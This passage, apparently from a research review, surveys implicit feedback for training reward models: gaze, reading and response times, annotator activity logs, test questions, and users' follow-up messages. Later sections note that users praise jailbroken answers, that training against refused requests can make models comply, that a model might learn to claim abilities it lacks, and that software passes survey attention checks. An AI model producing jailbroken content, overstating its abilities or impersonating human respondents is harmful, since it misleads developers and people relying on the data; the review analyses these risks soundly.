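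The two findings are compatible because the preferred answers in the laboratory study were also longer. For example, if people spend 0.50 seconds per word on a preferred answer of 60 words and 0.55 seconds per word on a rejected answer of 50 words, the preferred answer gets less time per word but more time in total (30 seconds compared with 27.5). A developer who divided reading time by length to remove the length bias could therefore reverse the relationship between reading time and preference.

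The laboratory effect was small. If the differences follow a normal distribution, picking the answer with the lower reading time per word would match the label in about 58 per cent of pairs. The labels also came from the original collection, not from the eye-tracking participants. The study therefore shows how people read answers that others had rated higher, which is weaker evidence about how they read answers they like themselves.

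Lopez-Cardona and colleagues then replaced the readers with a model that predicts reading times from the text. It also predicted more time per word for the rejected answers, though the difference was smaller. The model's predictions don't depend on which answers readers prefer, so at least some of the effect must come from the wording. Rejected answers may just contain words that are harder to read.

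### Reward models with simulated gaze

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, used predicted gaze instead of tracking anyone's eyes. In its method, GazeReward, a separate model estimates how long people would look at each word, and the reward model receives these estimates along with the text. On OASST1, the best version raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 65.5 to 71.5 per cent. On HelpSteer2, accuracy with the same base model rose from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent.

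The predicted gaze is computed entirely from text that the reward model already has, not from anyone's behaviour on these answers, so the gains are not evidence that behaviour can stand in for ratings. The predictions may still help by marking which words are hard or important, which a model with only about 6,000 training pairs might not learn on its own. Training with scrambled gaze estimates would show whether the estimates matter or whether the extra inputs make training easier in some other way.

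The most striking result has a similar problem. A version based on Mistral 7B improved from 41.2 to 60.5 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but the starting model was worse than chance, so almost any useful change would have produced a big gain. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also leave to future work whether a language model trained with GazeReward gives better answers. This matters because higher agreement did not reliably lead to better chatbots in the IFLLM results.

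### The last glance before a choice

Pictures are easier to study than text because an eye tracker only has to detect which picture someone is looking at. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people pairs of AI-generated images and asked which they preferred. They used a laboratory eye tracker, placed the images on the left or right at random, and tested their predictions on people who were not in the training data. Their results are therefore less exposed to two of the problems with IFLLM.

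For most of each trial, people divided their gaze about equally between the images. In the last second, their gaze shifted towards the one they were about to choose, and at the moment of decision they were looking at it about 80 per cent of the time. The last look alone predicted the choice with 76 per cent accuracy, while the other gaze features without it predicted the choice with 67.6 per cent accuracy. Average viewing time differed little, at 2.30 seconds for the chosen image and 2.13 for the other.

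The last look is of little use outside the laboratory. It comes just before someone presses a key to choose, so the researchers get the explicit label a moment later. A person who is just using a chatbot may never make a choice. The 67.6 per cent figure is a better guide to what gaze can reveal without an explicit choice, but even that comes from people who knew they had to decide.

Gaze may be more useful for showing how confident people are in their choices. Participants rated their confidence after each choice, and the researchers tried to distinguish high ratings from medium or low ones. The number of times participants switched their gaze between the images predicted this with 66.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.1 per cent for response time and 55.0 per cent for always guessing the more common category. Participants also switched more often per second when they were unsure, so the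 result does not just reflect longer trials.

A developer could use such a signal to give uncertain choices less weight in training. This would keep the explicit label and add some of the confidence information that workers' choices in IFLLM lacked. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not train a model this way, so it is unknown whether it would help.

### The privacy cost

Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track users' cursors or even their eyes without consent. In their study, workers gave consent, and the researchers recorded no video and anonymised worker IDs before releasing the data. A commercial website would have to ask for access to a webcam, but it can log cursor movements without any visible sign.

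The method would also require tracking people as they read the latest answers in each new round of training, because the random forest can't score an answer without a record of someone reading it. An ordinary reward model can score a new answer from its text.

Cursor logs can also reveal personal information, not just which answer someone liked. In *Learning Efficient Representations of Mouse Movements to Predict User Attention*, Arapakis and Leiva (2020) cite research that inferred people's age and gender from cursor movements. Latifzadeh and colleagues cite work that used cursor movements to identify individuals, so removing names and account numbers may not make a cursor log anonymous.

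## Response times and activity logs of people who label data

When people label data on a website, the site can log how long each choice took and how they scrolled, typed and paused before making it. These logs don't need to show which answer an annotator preferred, because the label already records that. They might show how strong the preference was, or whether the annotator worked carefully.

These two uses can conflict. A choice after two seconds could mean that one answer was obviously better, or that the annotator read neither.

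### Why a fast choice suggests a strong preference

An A-or-B label doesn't show whether a preference was slight or overwhelming, but annotators can rate its strength. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. Judgements of "slightly better" were not very consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. Strength ratings are therefore useful, but they take extra effort, whereas a website can record response times automatically.

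The usual explanation of how time relates to preference is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It assumes that people who compare two options gather noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, which is the difference in value between A and B, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a larger a. With a standard amount of noise, the model predicts:

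P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If the options are equally good, v is zero and the mean time is a², the longest it can be at that level of caution. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2av, so an ordinary reward model is consistent with this account but does not use the response times.

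Suppose a is 1. If v is 1.5, people choose A 95 per cent of the time and take 0.60 time units on average. If v is 3, they choose A 99.8 per cent of the time and take 0.33 units. Doubling the strength of the preference barely changes the choices but reduces the average time by almost half.

Combining the two formulas gives a simple measure of preference strength. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av). Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time gives v/a, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution.

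The model also predicts how much response times reduce the data needed. With a = 1 and n comparisons of the same pair, the variance of the estimated strength is about 1/(n(1 − tanh²v)) from choices alone and v/(n tanh v) from choices and times together. Matching the second method's precision with choices alone takes about 3.3 times as many comparisons when v is 1.5 and about 34 times as many when v is 3. When v is zero, the two variances are equal. Times help most when preferences are strong because almost everyone makes the same choice, leaving few exceptions from which to estimate the strength.

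### Real participants, simulated answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, assumed that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. To estimate the weights, they divided the average choice by the average response time for each pair of options, then fitted a linear regression to these ratios. They tested whether this estimator could identify a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of the person's time.

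Li and colleagues used three datasets of real choices and response times. In one, 42 people chose between gambles with food as the prize. In another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a reference snack. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and tested the estimator on new choices and times generated from the model, not directly on the participants' responses.

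The estimator that used response times as well as choices found the favourite more often than one that used choices alone. It also did better than asking mostly about close pairs, where choices are more informative. That strategy requires the researcher to guess in advance which pairs are close, and people take longer to choose between close options. Like the simulated clicks in research on search engines, such a test can't show that real people behave as the model predicts.

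The theory behind this estimator relies on many responses to each pair, but annotators who compare chatbot answers often see a pair only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train a second model to predict the mean time for each pair, t̂. The simplest approach would then be to choose the strength r that makes r × t̂ match the choices, but this makes r about 9 per cent too low if t̂ is 10 per cent too high.

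Their solution also uses a rough first estimate of the strength, r̃, which can come from the choices alone. Training minimises the average of

(choice − (time − t̂) × r̃ − r × t̂)²

The middle term corrects for the difference between the actual time and the predicted one. Suppose the true strength is 1.5 and the true mean time is 0.60. If t̂ is 10 per cent too high and r̃ is 10 per cent too low, the method gives about 1.49, an error of about 1 per cent. Because the two errors multiply, small ones have little effect on the result, but large ones can still matter.

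Sawarni and colleagues tested their method, which uses response times as well as choices, on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of AI-generated images. It recovered preferences more accurately than training on choices alone. For the Pick-a-Pic test, they simulated the choices and response times by scoring the images with an existing model and applying the drift-diffusion formulas to the differences between scores.

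### Averaging people who disagree

Both methods estimate one set of preferences at a time, but developers usually pool labels from many anonymous people. In pooled labels, a majority of choices can hide a strongly held minority view. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 30 per cent strongly prefer B (v = −2), with a equal to 1 for everyone. About 52 per cent of choices will be for A, even though the average preference is −0.25, which favours B.

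Using the average as the target is a moral choice as well as a statistical one, because it lets a few people with intense preferences outweigh a larger number with mild ones. It also assumes that preference strengths are comparable between people. A developer who wants each person to count equally would not want this correction.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* how developers who do want the average can estimate it even if each person makes only one choice. They multiply each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, then average the results. When a is 1, the weight is about 3 for a choice made after 0.25 time units, 1 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after one unit. They prove that, for any v, the weighted choices average exactly v, so the average over a mixed group is the group's average preference.

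Large weights for fast choices are a problem if some workers click without reading. A click after 0.1 units has a weight of about 9, so a few such clicks can outweigh many considered choices. Random clicks cancel out in a large sample but add a lot of noise. Clicks from a worker who always chooses the left answer cancel out only if the website randomises which answer appears on the left.

The method also requires a value for a, which measures caution. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the response times, mainly the fastest ones, and assume that it is the same for everyone. If caution varies, the estimate moves towards the least cautious person's value as the data grows. In the food-gamble data that Li and colleagues used, the fitted values ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. Since the mean time for an evenly matched pair is a², the least cautious person would take about half a second on average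 to decide and the most cautious about six seconds, even if their preferences were the same.

Unlike the previous two projects, this one included a test on real choices and response times. In 13,793 trials, 98 people chose between a smaller amount of money the same day and a larger amount after a delay of up to a year. The researchers first estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices and averaged the estimates to get a reference. They then drew anonymous samples and used cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely each method recovered the direction of that average. The method that used only choices levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, while the method that also used response times reached about 0.998 with 5,000 samples.

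The reference did not use response times, so it did not favour the new method. The improvement is small, though, with the angle between the estimate and the reference falling from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The trials also involved two amounts and a delay, which people can take in at a glance.

### When reading takes longer than deciding

Besides the decision itself, response time includes the time people take to perceive the options and press a button, which psychologists call non-decision time. Non-decision time averaged 0.75 seconds for the food gambles and 0.37 seconds for the snacks in Li and colleagues' fitted models. Leaving it in the data made almost no difference to their results.

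With chatbot answers, reading can take much longer than deciding. Suppose one time unit is ten seconds, so the decisions in the first example take 6.0 and 3.3 seconds, and reading each pair of answers takes a minute. If the developer uses the total times of 66.0 and 63.3 seconds, the stronger preference appears only about 15 per cent stronger than the other, when it is actually twice as strong. If the answers in that pair also take ten seconds longer to read, the stronger preference appears slightly weaker than the other.

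Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text, and show that their method is not very sensitive to small errors in it. Echenique and colleagues correct for a delay that is the same on every trial. Neither result helps much when reading takes most of the time and varies from pair to pair. A developer would have to measure reading time separately, for example by showing the preference buttons only after the annotator has finished reading, although some people will still decide while they read.

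Annotators also differ in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for one annotator and 418 for another. The researchers kept the faster annotator's data because this person was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. They may have been right, but reading 1,000 words in 108 seconds requires more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on the ratings, and people can also skim at a steady pace.

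A preference looks weaker than it is when the worker is distracted, and stronger when the worker hurries. Suppose a worker who earns a fixed fee per task lowers the decision threshold a from 1 to 0.5 to finish sooner, while the drift rate v stays at 1.5. The average decision time falls from 0.60 to 0.21 units, and the share of tasks on which the worker chooses the better answer falls from 95 to 82 per cent. A developer who assumes that a has not changed will conclude that the worker's preferences have become stronger, when the choices have become less reliable.

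One precaution is to compare response times only within the same person's work. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and uses only the order, so doubling all of a person's times doesn't change their ranking. The reward model learns to predict both this order and the preferred answers.

Training ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy item with a score of zero at the bottom. Each comparison's score s is the reward model's predicted gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The probability that a comparison comes next in the order is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all items not yet placed, including the dummy. Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If the reward model predicts a gap of 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one, the observed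 order has a probability of 42 per cent. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 17 per cent. Training therefore favours a larger gap for the faster choice, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty is the same in both cases.

In tests with simulated times, this method needed only 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match ordinary training. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, so the advantage came from the information in the times. But the simulation gave each group of comparisons its own fixed speed, and the method removes differences in speed between groups. Grouping comparisons by annotator does not correct for differences in answer length or lapses in attention within one person's work.

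The results with real annotators are less promising. Kaufmann and colleagues describe response time as a weak signal of preference strength in their annotation data, and in their language-model experiment they measured strength by how far annotators agreed. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' study of image preferences, response time identified confident choices only slightly better than guessing. Response times therefore seem better suited to quick choices between simple options than to comparisons of long answers.

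### Careful reading or a clear choice

Seeing what an annotator read gives developers more information than the total time spent alone. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers, using the mouse to reveal blurred text. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

Annotators who took longer to read agreed less often with the others. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which closely matched answers take longer to compare, although confusing answers would have the same effect. Going back to an answer was associated with more agreement, even though it also takes time. A slow response can therefore come from difficulty deciding or from careful checking, and the total time doesn't show which.

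Annotators reread something in 54 per cent of trials. They reread the answer they later chose in 38.4 per cent of cases and the rejected answer in 25.4 per cent. Of those who reread anything, 74 per cent returned to the chosen answer last. The researchers think this may be a final check before submitting. If so, it is as redundant as the last glance in the image study.

The annotators also tended to skip the ends of answers. The researchers excluded the 1.9 per cent of trials in which someone read less than a tenth of the words, but they point out that reading little is not always careless. An annotator doesn't need to finish an answer that starts badly enough. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to judge an annotator by activity alone.

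### Predicting the quality of work from the log

*Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011) was an early attempt to predict the quality of crowd work from activity logs alone. Jeffrey Rzeszotarski and Aniket Kittur recorded workers' behaviour during a task, including their scrolling, pauses and keystrokes, and trained models on these logs. The approach worked for classifying items, producing content and answering questions about a text, and models trained on one task also worked on related tasks.

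Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues applied the idea to training labels in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018). Mechanical Turk workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and models predicted from the workers' behaviour whether each label was correct and how accurate each worker was. The predictions helped combine several workers' labels and reduced the number of labels needed. They are especially useful for assessing new workers, who have no past work to check.

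In these tasks, researchers could check the work against a standard other than the worker's own taste. Preferences usually have no such standard, so a model trained on relevance labels might fail to identify careful work in a comparison of two poems. It could also penalise people who work in an unusual way. For example, a model that had learned to associate speed with errors would probably classify the professional reader of the story pairs as careless.

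Filtering by activity can also undo the benefit of response times. If developers remove the fastest choices as careless, they may also remove many of the strongest preferences. But keeping those choices and treating speed as a sign of strong preference gives careless clicks more weight, so developers first need independent evidence that the labeler was careful.

### Test questions with known answers

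Developers usually get such evidence from questions they already know the answers to, often called golden questions. These measure the annotator's accuracy rather than their behaviour. A common alternative is an instructed question, which tells people to select a particular option to show that they are paying attention.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that test questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To see why certainty matters, suppose an annotator pays attention 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of two answers at random. If the correct answer is certain, this annotator is right 90 per cent of the time, while someone who always guesses is right 50 per cent of the time. If careful people split evenly between the answers, both annotators are right half the time,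 so the question can't be used to tell them apart.

Even slight uncertainty makes a strict pass mark unfair. If careful people give the expected answer to each question 95 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of them will miss at least one of ten questions.

The researchers found suitable questions by selecting the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts could then check the selection.

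Liu and colleagues compared realistic test questions with instructed ones in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. For each type, they compared the accuracy on ordinary questions of annotators who answered every test question correctly and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the realistic questions, so these were better at identifying accurate annotators. Liu and colleagues suggest that people can easily spot an instructed question and pass it without reading anything else carefully.

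But accuracy here means agreement with an expected answer. If a reward model and most annotators are biased towards long answers, annotators with that bias could pass the selected questions while someone who judges more carefully fails them. Having experts check the questions would help if the experts do not share that bias.

Test questions also affect how people work, especially if passing brings a bonus. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that annotators who want the bonus for the least effort will work just hard enough to be fairly sure of passing. Extra test questions therefore help less than standard statistics suggests. In their model, the uncertainty about who passes, measured as variance, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n test questions rather than exponentially, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by only a little more than half.

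Test questions show how accurate an annotator is on average, but not whether they read a particular pair. An activity log covers every pair, but a developer needs other evidence to know which behaviour goes with good work. Test questions could provide that evidence for each annotator, and the developer could then use the log to find lapses between test questions.

### Whether a person did the work

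Test questions are also weaker now that annotators can ask a chatbot. Questions selected because a reward model is confident about them are ones that AI answers well, so a worker who copies a chatbot's choices could pass at least as easily as one who reads carefully.

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of research papers. Using keystroke data and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarising is tedious for people but easy for a chatbot. The estimate therefore does not show how many annotators would use a chatbot to choose between two answers, since choosing takes only a click.

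*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimated that workers used language models for about 30 per cent of summaries. Asking workers not to use the models and making them less convenient to use cut this by about half. Summaries written with AI were good but more alike than those people wrote themselves.

This similarity matters because developers often combine several people's labels to reduce errors. If a third of annotators copied the same model's choice, two or more would be copying it in about 26 per cent of three-person votes. The model's choice would then become the final label even when it was wrong, and agreement between annotators would rise even if the labels got worse.

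Software can also complete a whole task without a person. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI system that filled in online surveys by itself. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks, so passing such a check is no longer good evidence that a person was there. The study did not measure how many respondents on real platforms are automated.

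Activity logs can't readily replace human feedback labels. The models from 2011 and 2018 learned to separate careful people from careless ones, but were trained without examples of people copying a chatbot's answer or of software working alone. A person who copies an answer still scrolls, pauses and clicks, but their response time includes the wait for the chatbot, so it is a poor measure of how strong anyone's preference is.

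## Follow-up messages as ratings of chatbot answers

Chatbot users often say what they think of an answer in their next message, which is more direct evidence of their opinion than cursor movements or response times. Someone who writes "No, I wanted the short version" has in effect rated the previous answer. Developers can use a language model to find such messages in chat logs.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts these messages into four negative types and one positive type. In the hypothetical examples below, a user has asked for a vegetarian recipe.

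| Type | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "I mean a vegetarian dinner, not a snack." |
| Correction with details | Points out an error and explains how to fix it | "Fish sauce isn't vegetarian. Use soy sauce." |
| Correction without details | Only points out that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect." |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "How hot should the oven be?" |
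| Praise | Thanks the chatbot or confirms that the answer was good | "Thank you!" |

A request for clarification is the most ambiguous type. The answer lacked something, but the user may have liked it enough to start cooking.

To see how common such feedback is, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of conversations with 25 language models. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of those contained feedback. They counted 101 cases: 61 rephrasings or requests for clarification, 31 corrections and 9 cases of praise.

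They then had Mixtral, an open language model, search the same conversations for feedback. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 really were feedback, a precision of 43 per cent. Its recall, the share of all feedback that it found, was about 58 per cent. Many of the false alarms were debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked and then whether they could build one at home, which Mixtral classed as a request for clarification. Across the full log, Mixtral flagged about 174,000 examples, with roughly 15 complaints for every message of praise.

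### Training on praised answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three language models to imitate about 8,400 answers that users had praised. One person then compared 100 pairs of answers for each model, without knowing which came from the trained version. This person preferred the trained version 69, 81.5 and 77 per cent of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were similar, at 65, 74 and 78 per cent.

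The models had not learned to hold a conversation, however, so imitating almost any chatbot would have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on random chats instead, it still beat the original 75 per cent of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 78 per cent for the version trained on praised answers. With two other automatic judges, the difference was four and six points. Selecting praised answers seems to have helped a little, but most of the improvement came from learning to chat. The paper reports no human ratings for the version trained on random chats.

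The researchers also trained the largest model on complaints, using KTO, a method that can learn from unpaired good and bad answers. This raised the win rate by another one to four points, depending on the automatic judge.

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

A complaint shows which answer to avoid, but preference training also needs a better one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the better answer. The conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13 per cent of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, much lower than the 35 per cent that Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted by hand in LMSYS, partly because the two projects defined feedback differently.

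For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new answer to the original request. Each pair had this new answer as the preferred one and the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one. In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both answers. Shi and colleagues trained three small language models to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

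Training on pairs that included GPT-4's answers raised the length-corrected win rate of the model Phi 3 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent. Training on similar pairs from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, raised it to 32.5 per cent. GPT-4 had written and ranked the UltraFeedback answers without any user's reaction, so most of the gain did not depend on users' complaints. For another model, Qwen 2, the synthetic pairs worked slightly better (40.6 per cent compared with 39.4).

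Complaints looked more useful in a test on 540 requests from users who were not in the training data. When the judge had a checklist of what those users had said they wanted, LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on synthetic pairs in 50.8 per cent of comparisons. Without the checklist, it won 45.5 per cent and lost 38.8 per cent. This fits the idea that models can learn from complaints what users want. However, GPT-4 found the complaints, summarised the preferences, wrote the preferred answers and judged both tests, so its biases may explain some of the advantage.

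### Old answers as examples of what to avoid

Wang and colleagues used the WildFeedback complaints differently in *DRIFT*. They kept the logged answer as the rejected one, but had the model being trained write the preferred one after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. They first trained the model on 491 cases in which a user had complained and then been satisfied by a revised answer. The model then wrote new preferred answers in each round of training.

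After two rounds, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent. Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks. The model's answers to WildBench became about 10 per cent longer, and correcting for length cut the AlpacaEval gain from 9 points to 3.

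It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the complaints. The model still reached 51.0 on WildBench when it wrote its new answers without access to the complaints. When Wang and colleagues replaced the user data with UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model improved less, but a larger model improved more.

A simpler explanation is that the rejected answers came from older versions of ChatGPT. One of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores only 30 on WildBench. Qwen2.5's new answers would therefore usually be better than the logged ones, whether or not users had complained about them. Researchers could test this by using randomly chosen logged answers as the rejected ones, but the published comparisons don't include this control.

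### How well software finds feedback

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. More than half of these messages contained feedback. People can recognise such feedback fairly consistently. When two of the researchers separately labelled about 54 of the conversations, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated praise from complaints, and 0.60 for the full list of feedback types.

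A user's follow-up message can be an unreliable rating of a chatbot's answer. The software that searches for feedback can misclassify the message, a complaint can result from a poor prompt rather than a poor answer, and users can approve of answers that the developer doesn't want.

Language models often misclassify follow-up messages. On full conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected feedback with 61 per cent precision and 36 per cent recall, although it did much better on short excerpts. Picking messages at random would have given higher precision, because about 67 per cent of the messages in the full-conversation test contained feedback.

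When GPT-4o-mini also had to distinguish praise from complaints, only 30 per cent of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints, and 26 per cent of those it labelled as praise were praise. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on this harder task (55 per cent) than on the easier one (42 per cent). Merging praise and complaints into one category cannot lower accuracy if the messages and predictions stay the same, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the model does not appear to be a reliable detector in either test.

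GPT-4 did better in Shi and colleagues' check on 50 conversations. Of the complaints it flagged, 83 per cent were real, but it found only 48 per cent of all the real complaints. Random misses would be harmless, but if the detector misses polite or indirect complaints more often, the training data will mostly represent blunt users.

### When the prompt was the problem

A user might ask a chatbot for "something about Paris", get an answer about the city, and reply "No, Paris Hilton". The answer was reasonable despite the complaint, so training the model to avoid it would be a mistake.

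To find out how often poor prompts might explain feedback, Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven criteria, such as whether they were specific and required knowledge of a subject. In LMSYS, random prompts scored 0.31 on average, those that led to complaints 0.23 and those that led to praise 0.18. In WildChat, the scores were almost the same, at 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. The researchers describe LMSYS as a log of people testing chatbots, often with odd or poorly defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to everyday use. The same words of feedback may therefore mean different things in different products.

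Some users also expect more than a chatbot can do, and Shi and colleagues count a user's refusal to accept its limitations as a sign of dissatisfaction. If a chatbot admits that it can't do something and the user complains, training against that answer could teach the model to claim abilities it lacks.

Refusals were not a major cause of complaints. They made up less than 3 per cent of answers in both logs, and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among those that drew praise or randomly chosen answers.

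### Praise for harmful answers

A detector could identify every message correctly and still supply bad training data. Liu and colleagues read the low-quality LMSYS prompts that had led to praise and found that many were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The users praised the chatbot to encourage it to continue. The researchers don't say how many of the prompts were jailbreaks. In both logs, prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than random ones.

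In these cases, the praise is sincere and accurately records what the user wanted. Better detection can't help because the user's preference differs from the developer's target.

Developers can try to limit the damage when they create training answers. Shi and colleagues told the models that wrote preferred answers to make those answers safe, and used an automatic filter to remove some conversations, but they warn that these precautions are not foolproof. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which uses follow-up messages to revise unsatisfactory answers, includes a similar instruction for the model to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise".

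### Learning from what users complained about

A complaint often explains what to change, so Liu and colleagues tested whether its content improves training. They made three versions of the training data, each with new answers by GPT-4o-mini to 20,000 logged requests. The first used random requests. The second used requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, but GPT-4o-mini did not see the complaints. In the third, it saw the original answer and the complaint before writing a new answer.

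The researchers trained two models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they applied KTO to the original praised and criticised answers. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, 80 short questions written by people for testing chatbots, and on 500 questions from WildBench. WildBench scores can be negative. The WildBench scores here are not comparable with those in *DRIFT* because the judging instructions differed.

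| Log and training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, KTO on original answers | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, criticised, complaint hidden | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, criticised, complaint shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
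| WildChat, KTO on original answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, criticised, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, criticised, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints produced better results than random requests in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, but worse results in all four on WildBench, where the largest drop was from 56.2 to 31.8.

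Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because WildBench requests are longer and more clearly specified. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article and then complains that it is too long. GPT-4o-mini writes a shorter summary, and the model is trained to give that summary in response to the original request, which didn't mention length. Learning to guess what users want but haven't said may help with vague questions, but it can also make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

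Comparisons of the new answers support this explanation. When a reward model was given only the original request, it scored the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it in 19 per cent of LMSYS cases and 9 per cent of WildChat cases. When it was also given the complaint, these figures rose to 48 and 44 per cent. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint therefore didn't improve its answers on average, even when the scores took the complaint into account. These scores also came from a model, so people might judge the answers differently.

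### Are complaints safer than praise?

Complaints are probably safer to train on than praise. Training on praise makes the praised answer an example to copy, so if a user praises the answer to a successful jailbreak, that answer enters the training data. A complaint only marks an answer to avoid, and the developer can choose and check its replacement. Complaints are also far more common than praise, and many explain what went wrong.

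Complaints carry the opposite risk when users object to a refusal, because training against the refusal makes the model more likely to comply. In LMSYS and WildChat, refusals were rare enough that this was probably a small problem. It could be much larger in a product that gets many dangerous requests.

*DRIFT* provides only weak evidence that complaints are a better training signal than praise, because it tested them with different methods. Wang and colleagues used their own method to train on complaints and SPIN to train on praise. SPIN treats praised answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. Training on complaints raised the smaller model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7, while two rounds of SPIN reduced it to 37.9. But SPIN reduced the score even further, to 25.9, with UltraFeedback, where the preferred answers had nothing to do with users' praise. SPIN is therefore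 a more likely cause of the decline than the praise. It also trained the model to copy answers from older chatbots, which could make a newer model worse even if users had been right to praise those answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested safety and found that jailbreaks almost never succeeded before or after training with any of the methods. On a toxicity scale from 1 to 5, the original model scored 1.56, rising to 1.58 after two rounds of DRIFT and 1.70 after two rounds of SPIN. A third method that used no praised answers scored 1.66, so the small rise with SPIN is weak evidence against training on praised answers.

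The case for complaints therefore depends more on the argument about jailbreaks than on these experiments. A fair test would be to train the same model separately on equal numbers of complaints and praised answers, using the same method, and then have people score the results for quality and harm. Even if complaints proved safer, they might not be more useful. On WildBench, Liu and colleagues found no advantage in choosing requests that had drawn complaints over choosing requests at random.

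### Training without a detector

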